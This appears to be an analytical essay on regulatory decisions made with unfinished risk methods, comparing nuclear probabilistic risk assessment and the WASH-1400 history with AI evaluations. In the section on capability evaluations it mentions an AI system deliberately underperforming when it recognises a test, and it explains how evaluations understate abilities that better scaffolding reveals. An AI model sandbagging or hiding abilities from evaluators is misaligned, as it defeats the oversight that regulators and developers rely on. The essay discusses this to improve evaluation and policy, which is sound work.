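# Whether Regulatory Risk Decisions Should Rely on Unfinished Evaluation Methods

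## The question and the terms it uses

Public authorities that license nuclear plants, pesticides and other hazards often have to rule before the best analysis of the risk is ready. A newer method may well give a different answer from the old one, but it is unfinished, nobody has checked that it works, or the authority has never formally accepted it. Nuclear regulators have long faced the question of when to use such work and when to wait. The same question has since come up in artificial intelligence (AI), where companies release models based partly on tests that many researchers regard as immature.

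Nuclear regulators treat it as normal to make decisions before all the analysis is finished. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*, a set of answers to common questions for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016) write that regulators must often decide using what is currently known. The uncertainties are large, partly because the accidents that matter are rare and leave little data, and partly because plants differ. In 2013, for example, the NRC had to consider the restart of the Fort Calhoun plant in Nebraska while further analyses were still under way. Its staff addressed the narrower question of whether a restart before those analyses were complete would raise an immediate safety concern. The case appears in the NRC's *Integrated Risk-Informed Decisionmaking Process for Emergent Issues* (2020), its internal instruction for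 problems that come up at operating plants.

### What a licensing authority decides

A licensing authority is a public body whose permission a company needs before it may operate a plant or sell a product. It does not require proof to the point of certainty. For example, to issue an operating license, the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) must find "reasonable assurance" that the plant can run without endangering public health and safety and that it will comply with the regulations. "Reasonable assurance" does not correspond to a fixed probability.

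Once the license is in force, compliance with the rules creates a presumption that the public is adequately protected. New information about a hazard that was unforeseen, or is much more likely than previously thought, can rebut that presumption, but the NRC's staff bear the burden of proof. An unfinished analysis that points to danger can therefore prevent the authority from making a finding it must make before licensing, whereas after licensing the staff have to build a case on that analysis.

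### Probabilistic risk assessment

Most of the nuclear disputes involve probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which lists accident sequences and estimates the frequency and consequences of each. The NRC's introductory page, *Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)*, describes the procedure. The analyst starts with an initiating event, which challenges the plant, and draws an event tree, a diagram that branches wherever a safety system either works or fails. Each path through the tree is one accident sequence. For each system in the tree, the analyst also draws a fault tree, which traces the system's failure back to the part failures and human errors that could cause it.

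A short sequence shows the arithmetic. The scenario follows an NRC fact sheet, but the figures are invented. Suppose that a pipe carrying cooling water breaks once in 1,000 years of operation. The emergency pump then fails to start one time in 100, and the valve on the backup line fails to open one time in 50. The frequency of core damage by this path is

0.001 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0000002 per year,

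or once in five million years. The analyst repeats this for every path that ends in core damage and adds up the results, and the total is the core damage frequency. A Level 1 PRA stops there. Level 2 goes on to estimate how often radioactivity escapes from the plant and how much, and Level 3 estimates the harm to people and land.

The last factor is the weak point. It should be the probability that the valve fails when the pump has just failed, but one in 50 may be a fair figure only for valves in general. If the pump and valve share an electrical supply, the valve might fail half the time, which would raise the result to 0.000005 per year, 25 times as high for the same plant. A new PRA method is often a new way of estimating one such factor.

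That can be enough to decide a case. Suppose a newly found defect added only this sequence to the risk. The NRC treats a problem as having very low risk significance if it adds less than one in a million per year to the core damage frequency and meets other conditions. The first estimate is below that threshold and the second is above it. Before the 2020 revision of the instruction, the threshold was one in ten million, and both estimates would have exceeded it.

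### Capability and misuse evaluations

Tests of AI models rarely yield a frequency. A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, including dangerous tasks. An evaluator gives the model a series of tasks, scores the outputs and compares the scores with a baseline, such as an earlier model. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) note in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* that developers and regulators use these tests to judge whether a system is safe to deploy. They also list the conditions an evaluator must fix and report, including the tools the model may use, the number of queries it may make and the wording of the prompts. The score holds for the model under those conditions.

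A misuse evaluation tests how far a model helps a person cause harm. In its fullest form, some volunteers attempt a harmless stand-in for the dangerous task with the model's help, others attempt it without, and the evaluator compares the groups. This resembles what Carro and colleagues call an impact evaluation, in which researchers treat the AI's assistance as an intervention and measure its effect. Suppose 4 of 40 people succeed without the model and 9 of 40 succeed with it (again invented figures). The model's help is then estimated to raise the success rate by 12.5 percentage points, but with groups this small, chance alone could easily produce such a gap.

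Neither kind of test measures risk in the PRA sense. A capability score is closer to the probability on a single branch of an event tree, because it estimates how likely the model is to complete a task that someone gives it. Estimating how often people will try, and whether something else would stop them, requires other evidence.

### Three meanings of "unfinished"

People who call a method unfinished may mean that research on it is incomplete. The NRC committed itself to wider use of PRA in its 1995 policy statement, *Use of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Methods in Nuclear Regulatory Activities*, but conceded there that its methods were not fully developed for some human failures. It named errors of commission, in which an operator takes a wrong action rather than omitting a right one, and the influence of management on human reliability.

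They may instead mean that the method lacks validation, which is evidence that it measures what it is supposed to measure in the conditions where people use it. A method can be complete, published and easy to run without having been validated. In *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) call for results that are consistent within the experiment and carry over to other settings, and they find current AI testing weak on the second requirement. They cite a figure that, by December 2023, fewer than 6% of generative AI evaluations accounted for how people interact with the system.

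Or they may mean that the method lacks approval, the formal act by which an authority accepts a method for a stated use. A method can be approved without being validated, as the NRC's treatment of low radiation doses shows. In 1995 a commenter urged the agency to drop the assumption that cancer risk rises in a straight line from zero dose. The NRC kept it on the advice of international and national scientific bodies, in the absence of convincing evidence for a safe threshold, and expected the debate over its realism to go on for years. The assumption was approved and in daily use while its accuracy at low doses remained unsettled. A well-tested method can also lack approval because the authority has not yet considered it.

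Whether a PRA is acceptable also depends on its stated use. Ordinary PRA models leave out pipe failures, and the NRC accepts that for most purposes. But a plant owner who wants to change pipe inspections has to include these failures, as the agency explains in *Acceptability of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results for Risk-Informed Activities* (2020), its guide to judging whether a PRA can support a decision.

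### How a method gains standing

A method begins to gain standing when its authors declare it complete. The declaration is weak evidence of quality, but without it reviewers have no fixed version to examine.

The NRC wants peer reviewers of a PRA to have done such analyses themselves, not just reviewed them, and neither the reviewers nor their direct supervisors should have taken part in the work under review. A new method needs two reviews, one of the method itself and another when an analyst builds it into the model of a particular plant.

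A professional body may then write the method, or requirements that the method can meet, into a consensus standard. Two American engineering societies, one for mechanical and one for nuclear engineers, maintain the standard for PRA. Such standards lag behind research. The version that the NRC endorsed in 2009 neither defined newly developed methods nor set requirements for them, according to *RG 1.200, Revision 3 Briefing for the ACRS Full Committee* (2020), a presentation by NRC staff to the agency's advisory committee on reactor safety.

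Endorsement by the regulator is a separate step, and the NRC usually attaches exceptions to it. Its main effect is to reduce the work of NRC staff, who need not examine the underlying PRA in depth if a company follows the endorsed standard and review process. They can concentrate on key assumptions and the peer reviewers' concerns. The guide that announces the endorsement is not binding, so a company may use another method if it provides a sufficient basis for the Commission's findings.

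An authority can also accept a method for a single case, sometimes well before any standard covers it. The NRC defines a "consensus method" as one that it has used or accepted for the specific application, a looser meaning than the term suggests. Such a method may also be published, peer reviewed or widely adopted, but the definition does not require it to be.

Adoption in law comes last, if at all. US regulations require the holder of a combined license, which covers both construction and operation, to develop a PRA before loading fuel. The PRA must cover the accident types and operating modes for which endorsed standards exist one year before the scheduled loading date, and the holder must upgrade it every four years. The requirement expands as more standards are endorsed, so it could become law before the set of standards was complete.

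### What a decision-maker can do with an unfinished method

There are six courses, and a decision-maker may combine them.

- Ignore the method and decide with established ones. A 2004 NRC staff plan for improving PRA quality allowed decisions to go ahead with the methods then available until the remaining guidance was ready.
- Wait, and postpone the decision until the method is complete or approved. In the meantime a running plant keeps running and a proposed one stays unbuilt, so delay has quite different effects in the two cases.
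- Use it for ranking only. This is relative use, which compares options with each other, as opposed to absolute use, which takes the number as the true level of risk. An error that inflates every figure tenfold ruins absolute use and leaves the ranking intact. An error in one sequence alone can spoil both.
- Use it as a bound. The analyst makes pessimistic assumptions and asks whether the answer is still acceptable. The NRC lets analysts leave a hazard such as high wind out of the detailed model if a "demonstrably conservative" calculation puts its core damage frequency below one in a million per year. The adverb matters, since a bound needs evidence that it really is pessimistic.
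- Act on it as a precaution, treating the plant or product as dangerous because the unfinished work gives serious grounds for concern or cannot rule the danger out.
- Decide provisionally, with a duty to revisit the decision at a set date or when the missing work arrives.

The NRC has applied the last course to its own guidance. It issued its guide on PRA acceptability for trial use in February 2004, ran five trial applications and revised the text in light of them (NRC, 2007). But a duty to revisit guidance does little if the date can pass without consequence. In March 2022 the agency issued a sister guide, for reactors that do not use ordinary water as coolant, for a two-year trial that ended in May 2024. More than two years later, in August 2026, it issued a revision with minimal changes, again for trial use, so that applicants could keep using it, according to a notice reprinted by the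 law firm Daeryun Law (2026).

### Relaxing a requirement and tightening one

An authority can use the same method to loosen a rule or to add one, and the 1995 policy statement provides for both. In the public comments on the draft, one commenter thought it was biased toward deregulation, while another feared it would add an extra layer of regulation.

The more serious error depends on whether a method is used to relax a requirement or to add one. For a relaxation, it is a false clearance, a finding that a dangerous system is safe, and the public bears the consequences. For a new requirement, it is a false alarm, a finding that a safe system is dangerous, and the consequences fall first on the company. NRC procedure reflects this difference. A company that wants to relax its license conditions has to keep any increase in risk small and preserve both safety margins and defense in depth, the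 practice of never relying on a single barrier. NRC staff who want to impose a new requirement on an existing plant generally have to satisfy the Backfit Rule, and the NRC uses PRA to help judge whether the change would substantially increase protection.

A single threshold for "good enough to use" is a poor idea because whether a method is good enough depends on the decision it supports. A crude method that probably overstates risk can support dropping a requirement if even its estimate is tiny. A large estimate from the same method is a weak basis for a costly new requirement, since the risk may appear large only because of the overstatement.

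### Who decides in AI

So far the authority and the applicant have been separate parties, but most AI models have no such authority. The developer usually makes the deployment decision, which is whether to release a model, restrict it or hold it back. The company tests the model or invites outsiders to test it, and compares the results with its capability thresholds, the levels at which its own policy requires stronger safeguards. If the tests cannot show that the model is below a threshold, the company may treat it as above, which is called precautionary classification. Weidinger and colleagues point out that developers base deployment decisions partly on static benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, although such benchmarks are poorly suited to showing how a system performs in the world.

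A developer can usually release an AI model without any public body first finding reasonable assurance of its safety. The European Union's AI Act is a partial exception, though some of its evaluation duties take effect before the standards for meeting them are in place. The upper steps toward approval are also mostly absent, and in practice an AI evaluation method gains standing when the company that built the model chooses to rely on it.

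## The arguments for using unfinished methods and for waiting

Policymakers who act on limited evidence may adopt ineffective or even harmful measures, while those who wait for stronger evidence may leave the public unprotected. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the research for policymakers, calls this the "evidence dilemma". A nuclear or pesticide regulator with a draft analysis faces the same choice. Many of the arguments on either side depend on how often the unfinished method is wrong, which is usually unknown.

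### A worked example

In this invented example, an authority must license or refuse a system that has a 10% chance of being unsafe. Licensing an unsafe system causes a loss of 100, in arbitrary units, and refusing a safe one causes a loss of 10. A correct decision causes no loss. Without any test, licensing has an expected loss of 0.10 × 100 = 10 and refusing has an expected loss of 0.90 × 10 = 9, so refusing is slightly better. The two options have the same expected loss when the chance that the system is unsafe is one in eleven, or about 9.1%.

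Now suppose that a draft test exists. Its specificity, the share of safe systems that pass, is 0.8. Its sensitivity, the share of unsafe systems that fail, is s. If the authority licenses whatever passes and refuses whatever fails, its expected loss is

0.10 × (1 − s) × 100 + 0.90 × 0.2 × 10 = 11.8 − 10s.

False alarms add a fixed 1.8 to the loss, and false clearances add an amount that varies with s. Acting on the test produces a smaller loss than refusing only if s is above 0.28. At s = 0.7, the loss is 4.8, roughly half the loss from refusing.

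The authority could also wait for a finished test with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.95. The expected loss would then be 0.95 plus the loss from the delay. Waiting is better than using a draft test with s = 0.7 if the delay adds less than 3.85 to the loss. If each month of delay adds 1, the finished test has to arrive in under 3.85 months.

| Sensitivity of the draft test | Loss from acting on it | Best choice today | Waiting wins if delay costs less than |
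|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10.8 | Refuse (loss 9) | 8.05 |
| 0.3 | 8.8 | Act on the test | 7.85 |
| 0.5 | 6.8 | Act on the test | 5.85 |
| 0.7 | 4.8 | Act on the test | 3.85 |
| 0.9 | 2.8 | Act on the test | 1.85 |

The default decision also depends on how likely danger is. If the chance is 5% instead of 10%, licensing without a test gives a loss of 5 and refusing gives a loss of 9.5, so the default becomes licensing. Using the draft test now gives a loss of 6.9 − 5s, so it helps only if s exceeds 0.38. The test can now only lead the regulator to refuse systems it would otherwise license, whereas under a default of refusing it could only lead the regulator to license more. The error to worry about therefore changes from clearing a dangerous system to rejecting a safe one, as it does between relaxing a rule and adding one.

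The s of an unvalidated method is unknown, and often its specificity is too. An authority with a rough idea of s can still work with its average, because the loss falls in a straight line as s rises. If every value from 0 to 1 seemed equally likely, the average would be 0.5 and the expected loss 6.8, which is still better than 9. But treating all values as equally likely is also a judgment, and a generous one if the test's designers may have missed the main route to harm.

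### The case for using what exists

In 2000 a US appeals court enforced a legal duty to use the best available evidence, at least for drinking water. For each contaminant, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets a health goal, which is the level at which it expects no harm to anyone. The agency first proposed a goal of zero for chloroform, a by-product of chlorination, because it assumed that a carcinogen carries some risk at every dose. An expert panel then concluded that chloroform was unlikely to cause cancer below a certain dose. The EPA agreed in March 1998 and proposed a goal of 300 parts per billion. But in December it adopted zero because its Science Advisory Board could not finish deliberating before the statutory deadline.

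Two chemical industry associations sued and won in *Chlorine Chemistry Council v. E.P.A.* (D.C. Circuit, 2000). The judges ruled that the EPA could not reject the best available evidence merely because later evidence might contradict it, which is always possible. It made no difference that the agency called its rule "interim." The EPA had also pointed to uncertainty about how much chloroform people take in from sources other than drinking water, which might have lowered the goal to 70. The judges replied that this uncertainty could justify choosing 70, the bottom of the credible range, but not zero.

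The ruling gives supporters of early use less than they might like. The statute required "the best available, peer-reviewed science", and the panel's work had already passed independent peer review, although the agency's own board had not endorsed it. The case for using an unreviewed draft would have been much weaker. The duty to use the best available science also does not inherently favor caution, since industry used the newer science here to challenge a stricter goal.

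The chloroform case also illustrates the more general argument that the old method may be worse than the draft. People who object to a draft's faults often overlook that the authority will use something else in its place. Suppose the established test in the worked example has a sensitivity of 0.4 and a specificity of 0.9. Acting on it gives a loss of 6.9, so the draft is the better choice once its s exceeds 0.49. A draft that misses 40% of unsafe systems is poor, but it is still better than the established test.

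Established tests can get worse with age, at least in AI. In *The Benchmark Ceiling*, Esposito and Zhang (2026) treat a benchmark as a set of questions, each of which separates models best when its difficulty is close to the limit of what the leading models can do. As models improve, the easy questions stop distinguishing between them. Questions that leak into training data also become less useful. Esposito and Zhang cite SuperGLUE, a language benchmark on which models passed the human level within eighteen months of its introduction. Their analysis is theoretical, but it undermines the worked example's assumption that the finished test will still have a sensitivity of 0.95 when it arrives. A method for analyzing a reactor that changes little over decades does not have this problem, so the case for waiting is stronger in nuclear power than in AI.

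Delay is also a decision with consequences. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) concludes that public bodies cannot wait for definitive proof of every risk. It recommends that they act on the best available evidence, state the uncertainties, monitor what happens and revise their controls. This is close to the provisional decision that nuclear regulators sometimes make. But delay can do little harm, at least to the public, when the nuclear plant has yet to be built. The fact that delay has consequences therefore does not settle whether to wait, but anyone who wants to wait has to quantify those consequences and say when the method will be finished.

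Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, distrust the demand for more proof. They recall that the tobacco and fossil-fuel industries called for further research in order to postpone regulation. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take no action on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". S. J. Green, once head of research at British American Tobacco, later wrote that a "demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay". Casper and colleagues see a similar pattern in AI policy. They direct part of their criticism at a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors, who argued that risks should meet a high evidentiary standard before policymakers adopt "highly committal" policy. Casper and colleagues complain that five of those seventeen people had undisclosed ties to companies.

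They also argue that evidence builds up faster for some risks than for others. Counting a model's openly offensive answers is far easier than tracing its effects on society, and there is no data on a kind of accident that has never happened. The space shuttle Challenger, for example, flew nine successful missions before the 1986 launch that destroyed it. An authority that acts only on finished evidence will therefore tend to neglect the hazards that are hardest to study.

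The history gives good reason to ask who wants the delay, but weaker reason to trust any particular draft. Tobacco and climate change are famous because the early warnings were right, and a fair count would include early warnings that proved wrong. A critic's financial interest is also not evidence about s. The worked example does support a limit on how much proof anyone may reasonably demand. The authority needs grounds to think that s is above 0.28, or above 0.49 if the old test is the alternative. Requiring s to reach 0.95 before any use ignores the harm that could occur in the meantime.

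Casper and colleagues concede part of the case for waiting. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they go about it. They write that thin evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, though not always a decisive one. They think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules produce evidence. They list fifteen such rules, including registration of advanced models, risk assessments by independent third parties, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. Bommasani and his co-authors had also called for a registry, testing and incident reporting, so the two camps disagree less than their rhetoric suggests. Casper and colleagues object that the article by Bommasani and his co-authors gave regulators no particular role in these measures.

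Developers may object that the fifteen rules are burdensome, or that they will lead to tougher ones. Casper and colleagues answer that large developers have already promised to do what the most expensive rules require, and that if tougher rules follow, it will be because the new information persuaded people. The first answer applies less well to a small company that has promised nothing. Still, the distinction between gathering information and acting on it is useful for unfinished methods, because an authority can require every applicant to run a draft test and hand over the results well before it is willing to refuse a license because of them.

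### The case for waiting

The most direct argument for waiting is that nobody knows an unfinished method's error rate. Caban (2026) makes this argument in *Measurement Without Validity* about tests of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in many steps. Such a test usually has three stages, which generate tasks, simulate the user or the surroundings, and score the result. Caban argues that the errors multiply. If the stages keep 70%, 80% and 75% of the valid signal, the whole test keeps 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 42%. The faults can be crude. In one study he cites, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of a benchmark's airline booking tasks.

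Caban also surveyed 55 papers on such evaluations and found that 26 reported no measure of agreement between scorers beyond chance. He proposes a minimum agreement of 0.80, on a standard scale where 1 is perfect, for scores that decide whether a system is released. He chose the papers to cover known kinds of failure, so 26 of 55 is not an estimate for the whole field. He also calls the multiplication rule a heuristic, not a theorem. More seriously, as he acknowledges, scorers can agree perfectly about a badly designed task, so a test could meet his threshold and its s would still be unknown.

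The worked example partly supports the argument about error rates. If s might be 0.1, acting on the draft is worse than refusing. But an unknown error rate is not necessarily high, and many approved methods never had their error rates measured either. The choice depends on which side of the break-even point s is likely to fall, and expert judgment may be able to determine that long before anyone can state s precisely.

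Applicants also object on grounds of fairness. A company that spends years preparing an application needs to know what evidence the authority will want, and a draft method can change that halfway. The Washington Legal Foundation (WLF), a US advocacy group, supported such a complaint against the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). According to WLF's *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments, L.L.C.* (2025), the FDA told makers of e-cigarette liquids that they could omit certain information, then denied their applications for lacking it. A federal appeals court agreed with the companies and called the change a "surprise switcheroo".

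In April 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously threw out that decision. According to the National Law Review, the justices thought that the appeals court had read ambiguous guidance, full of caveats, as if it were a firm commitment. They asked whether the agency had changed its position and, if so, whether it had given a satisfactory reason. As JD Supra's *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments* points out, they did not decide whether the companies had received fair notice, because that issue was not before them, so the fairness argument was not rejected on its merits. A regulator would do better to publish the draft method early and announce a date from which results will count than to respond to the ruling by hedging all its guidance, which would protect it in court but leave applicants no wiser. Lack of notice increases the harm done by a wrongful refusal, and the authority can reduce that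 harm without knowing s.

Unfinished work also makes it easier for each party to pick the draft that suits it. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 2,664 public comments on possible US rules for AI. The research cited was split almost evenly between peer-reviewed articles and preprints, which are papers posted before peer review, and commenters of every type used both. The paper also describes earlier work on tobacco rules, where opponents relied more than supporters on sources that were not peer reviewed or had conflicts of interest.

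Suppose that in the worked example there are three independent draft tests, each with a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.8, and the applicant submits whichever one it passes. An unsafe system then has three chances to pass, so the combined sensitivity drops to about 0.34 and the expected loss rises from 4.8 to 6.6. If the authority required all three results and followed the majority, the expected loss would be 3.1. The harm comes from letting the applicant choose which result to submit. An authority can prevent this by fixing the tests, their versions and its response to each result in advance.

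Waiting would not cure selective citation, because partisans can select from finished research too. Tran and colleagues report another study, which found that only 5% of the papers cited by US congressional committees and think tanks were cited by both political sides. But finished research has a fixed text, so an opponent can at least check the citation.

Relying on a draft can also damage trust, because the authority may later have to disown it, as the NRC disowned parts of its Reactor Safety Study in 1979. Companies will then have wasted money adapting to the draft, and people who already doubted the authority will have another reason to doubt it. If the expected loss from a withdrawal is 2, the break-even sensitivity in the example rises from 0.28 to 0.48. But an agency can also lose trust by keeping a figure it no longer believes, as the EPA did with chloroform. It can lower the risk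 by saying at the start how unsure it is. It is hard to say how much this warning helps when the number turns out to be wrong, because the public often remembers the number but not the warning.

### What a capability evaluation can support

For AI models, s is unknown because evaluations can miss abilities. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that capability evaluations establish lower bounds on what a model can do. A model that breaks into a computer during a test has that ability, but one that fails may have it too if the evaluators did not know how to bring it out.

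Their example involves GPT-4 Turbo, now an old model. On one benchmark, it exploited only 5% of a set of buffer overflows, a type of software flaw. Another team then built better scaffolding, the software that surrounds a model and gives it tools and instructions. With it, the model exploited 71% of the flaws on a single attempt and all of them with repeated attempts. A regulator with a pass mark between 5% and 71% would have changed its verdict on the same model.

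Barnett and Thiergart are more hopeful about assessing misuse by people than about assessing harm a system might cause on its own. To assess misuse, evaluators need only be better than attackers at getting dangerous help from the model. They can have advantages that attackers lack, such as access to a version without safety training. That advantage disappears if someone steals or publishes the model's weights, the numbers that define it. In 2024, Barnett and Thiergart did not think evaluators were better than attackers at getting such help in practice.

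To assess a system acting on its own, evaluators would need to bring out everything it can do, including things no human has thought of. The system might also do badly on purpose if it recognized the test. Barnett and Thiergart consider these limits fundamental as long as evaluators judge models only by observed behavior. They see a similar limit in forecasting future models' abilities, because nobody can guarantee that a harmless early version of an ability will appear before the dangerous one. Evaluators also cannot test for threats they have not thought of.

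For these reasons, a failed safety test is strong evidence and a pass is weak evidence. Suppose that in the worked example the specificity is 1, meaning a safe system never fails. If the chance of danger is 5% and the authority would license by default, acting on the test reduces the expected loss for any s above zero. If the chance is 10% and the authority would refuse by default, s has to exceed 0.1, because the authority is now using passes to license systems it would otherwise have refused. An unvalidated test is therefore a much safer basis for stopping a release than for permitting one. The specificity of real evaluations is a little lower than this example assumes, because a model that succeeds at a test task does not always succeed at the corresponding crime.

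The regulatory proposal appears in a companion paper. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, want developers to publish the assumptions behind their evaluations and defend them before outside experts. For an existing model there are three main ones:

- The evaluators have considered every relevant route to harm.
- A model that fails the stand-in tasks would also fail the real ones.
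- The evaluators have drawn out the model's full ability, or at least as much as an attacker could.

If the defense is inadequate, regulation could require development to stop, even if no test has shown any danger. This makes refusal the default whenever s is unknown, a consistent position for someone who thinks the potential harm is catastrophic. If licensing an unsafe system causes a loss of 1,000 instead of 100, refusing is the better default whenever the chance of danger exceeds about 1%. Someone who believes the chance is far smaller, or who puts a high value on the model's benefits, will reject the default as well as the test.

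I have to add one qualification to the claim that passes are weak evidence: weak is not worthless.

In the worked example, a pass on a test with s = 0.7 lowers the chance of danger from 10% to 4%, low enough to justify a license. A pass with s = 0.28 lowers it only to 9.1%, the point at which licensing and refusing have the same expected loss.

### One action under every credible reading

An authority that cannot determine s precisely can still ask whether its decision depends on it. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) proposes that any institution relying on an AI system's output prepare a "validity case", a reasoned account of the evidence for each claim behind a decision. Under this proposal, if the evidence leaves several credible possibilities open, the assessor should ask whether the same action is justified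 under all of them. If it is, the uncertainty need not prevent the decision. If different possibilities would justify different actions, the institution may not simply choose the most convenient possibility.

In the worked example, suppose experts agree only that s lies between 0.4 and 0.9. Acting on the test beats the default throughout that range, whether the chance of danger is 5% or 10%. If they agree only that s lies between 0.1 and 0.9, the right action depends on the value of s, and the draft fails the criterion.

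More data will not always narrow the range. Mukundan and colleagues show that when two explanations predict the same observations, no number of those observations can show which is correct. Suppose the draft test fails 25 of every 100 systems. It may be that 10 of the 100 are unsafe, and the test catches 7 of them and gives 18 false alarms. Or 20 may be unsafe, and the test catches 9 and gives 16 false alarms. In the first case the authority should act on the test, for a loss of 4.8 against 9 for refusing everything. In the second it should refuse everything, for a loss of 8 against 12.6 for acting on the test. Testing another thousand systems would not show which case is true. The authority needs to run the test on systems it already knows are unsafe and count how many it catches.

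Mukundan and colleagues recommend a response to each finding an assessor might reach. If a claim has no defensible meaning, the institution must reformulate or drop it. If the claim is meaningful but the evidence is too thin, the institution should gather more evidence, narrow the use or stop relying on the claim. If the evidence supports a limited use, the institution may rely on the claim for that use alone, with monitoring. If the evidence contradicts the claim, the institution should suspend its reliance and reconsider past decisions. An unfinished method will often qualify for limited use, for example to rank options but not to set an absolute level of risk.

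Mukundan and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal is untested, and they wrote it for decisions about people. Their main example is an employer who rejects applicants because a model predicts that they will soon leave. In that setting, they insist that uncertainty must never count as proof of a personal failing. Reactors and AI models are not owed the same benefit of the doubt, and precautionary classification deliberately withholds it. The criterion also depends heavily on which possibilities count as credible. A determined opponent can usually describe a possibility in which s is close to zero, and if it counts as credible, no draft test would qualify for clearing a system.

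Setting a test aside is not neutral for a licensing authority either. An employer who ignores an unreliable score can still interview the applicant, but a regulator who ignores a draft test falls back on the default. In the worked example, that means refusing at a 10% chance of danger and licensing at 5%. The regulator has to choose and defend that default before anyone argues about the test.

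## The Reactor Safety Study, 1974–1979

The *Reactor Safety Study*, usually known by its document number, WASH-1400, was the first full PRA of nuclear power plants. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power in the United States, began it in 1972 and circulated a draft in 1974. The NRC took over the AEC's regulatory work in January 1975 and published the final report that October. In January 1979 the NRC announced that it did not regard the study's estimate of overall risk as reliable.

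### Why the AEC wanted a number

WASH-740, a 1957 AEC study, had already estimated that a worst-case reactor accident could cause 3,400 deaths and $7 billion in property damage. The likelihood of such an accident was still a guess. A poll of experts suggested about one in a million per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year), but the AEC admitted that nobody knew the exact figure or ever would.

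Wellock (2021), in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, recounts that a 1960s attempt to update WASH-740 produced higher damage estimates because reactors had grown. One contractor used sparse operating data to estimate that there would be at most one major accident per 500 years of reactor operation, which would allow up to two a year in a fleet of 1,000 reactors. A second estimate put the frequency between one in 100 million and one in ten quadrillion. The regulatory staff considered these estimates useless, and the AEC did not publish the update.

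Senator Mike Gravel of Alaska asked to see it. The AEC refused but promised a new study. It planned to use a few staff and about $200,000, and the staff made no progress. By early 1972 the agency badly needed to restore its credibility. A court had ruled against it over its environmental reviews, and opponents accused it of stifling a staff witness at hearings on emergency cooling. The AEC recruited an outsider, Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and the project grew to nearly 60 experts and several million dollars.

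Stephen Hanauer, the AEC adviser who met Rasmussen to plan the work, had wondered whether the agency dared to start "till we really know how". Rasmussen warned him that the result would lack precision. Hanauer accepted that the team might have to learn by trying, because estimating consequences without probabilities would only produce another WASH-740.

Congress had its own political use for the result before anyone had shown that the method could produce it. In August 1972 the AEC's chairman told the congressional committee overseeing the agency that the study would help it recommend changes to the Price-Anderson Act, which guarantees money for claims after a nuclear accident. This purpose appears in a policy statement sent to Congress by the NRC's chairman, Joseph Hendrie (1979). A 1974 bill to extend the act would have made the extension depend on a congressional review of the study.

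### The draft of 1974

The draft probably dates from August 1974, although the policy statement gives April. The AEC's regulatory staff, who reviewed the draft that autumn, within months of receiving it, described it as dated August 1974 and distributed on 20 August. The August date also fits the recollection of Saul Levine, who worked on the study, that about a dozen people read a preliminary version in the summer of 1974, before the draft came out.

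The staff set out their comments in the Atomic Energy Commission's *Review of the Reactor Safety Study* (1974). Their covering letter cited an AEC policy on the use of the draft. Under that policy, the staff would wait to take further steps to apply the draft's methods and results until outsiders had commented and the agency had issued and evaluated a final report.

The staff called the study a breakthrough and were in "substantial agreement" with its main conclusions, that the risk was very low and smaller than most other risks people face. Their agreement depended on their judgment of how the draft's errors balanced, because they thought it overstated the frequency of core meltdown but left out some accidents that might matter and was too optimistic about some of the consequences.

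They also had two basic reservations about the method. With so little experience to check it against, the calculation depended on how well the analysts could imagine what might go wrong. It also multiplied many factors, some of which might not be independent.

Other criticisms were more specific. The draft gave an uncertainty range for its final risk figures but no calculation to support it. Some of its failure rates came from equipment outside the nuclear industry. The team had analyzed only two reactors, Surry 1 and Peach Bottom 2, and applied the results to 100 plants without establishing how typical those two were.

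The staff also objected to the study's use of medians. The study described uncertain probabilities with a log-normal distribution, a lopsided curve on which a few very high values pull the mean well above the median. The staff estimated that using the median made accidents look about half as likely as they should have. The choice mattered because the uncertainty was already wide. When the mean of a log-normal distribution is twice the median, the 95th percentile is about seven times the median.

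WASH-1400 set earthquakes aside as insignificant, but the staff found its treatment of them too shallow to justify doing so. The draft put the yearly chance of an earthquake stronger than a plant had to withstand at between one in 10,000 and one in a million, and the chance that systems would then fail badly enough to melt the core at between one in ten and one in 100. Multiplying the two higher figures gives a yearly chance of one in 100,000, which is a fifth of WASH-1400's total of about one in 20,000 for core melt from all causes.

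### The final report and its reception

In October 1975, with the final report already in proof, a small group drawn mainly from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) staff spent two weeks checking it. Darrel Eisenhut, a member of the group, described the review three years later at a public meeting, transcribed in the NRC's *Briefing on Use of WASH-1400 by NRC Staff* (1978). The group had no executive summary and no details of the consequence model, the part of the study that estimated health effects and property damage. The report was not revised to reflect anything they found. In draft findings dated 28 October, the group described the method as appropriate and correctly applied, but warned that many outside commenters might feel the study had not answered their comments.

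The NRC published the report two days later. In its press release, the agency put the chance that a reactor accident would kill a person living near a plant at one in five billion per year and described nuclear plants as about 10,000 times less likely to produce fatal accidents than other human activities. The agency's chairman called the report "soundly based and impressive work". Commissioner Victor Gilinsky later recalled that the report's schedule was tied to a legislative deadline in Congress of about 3 November.

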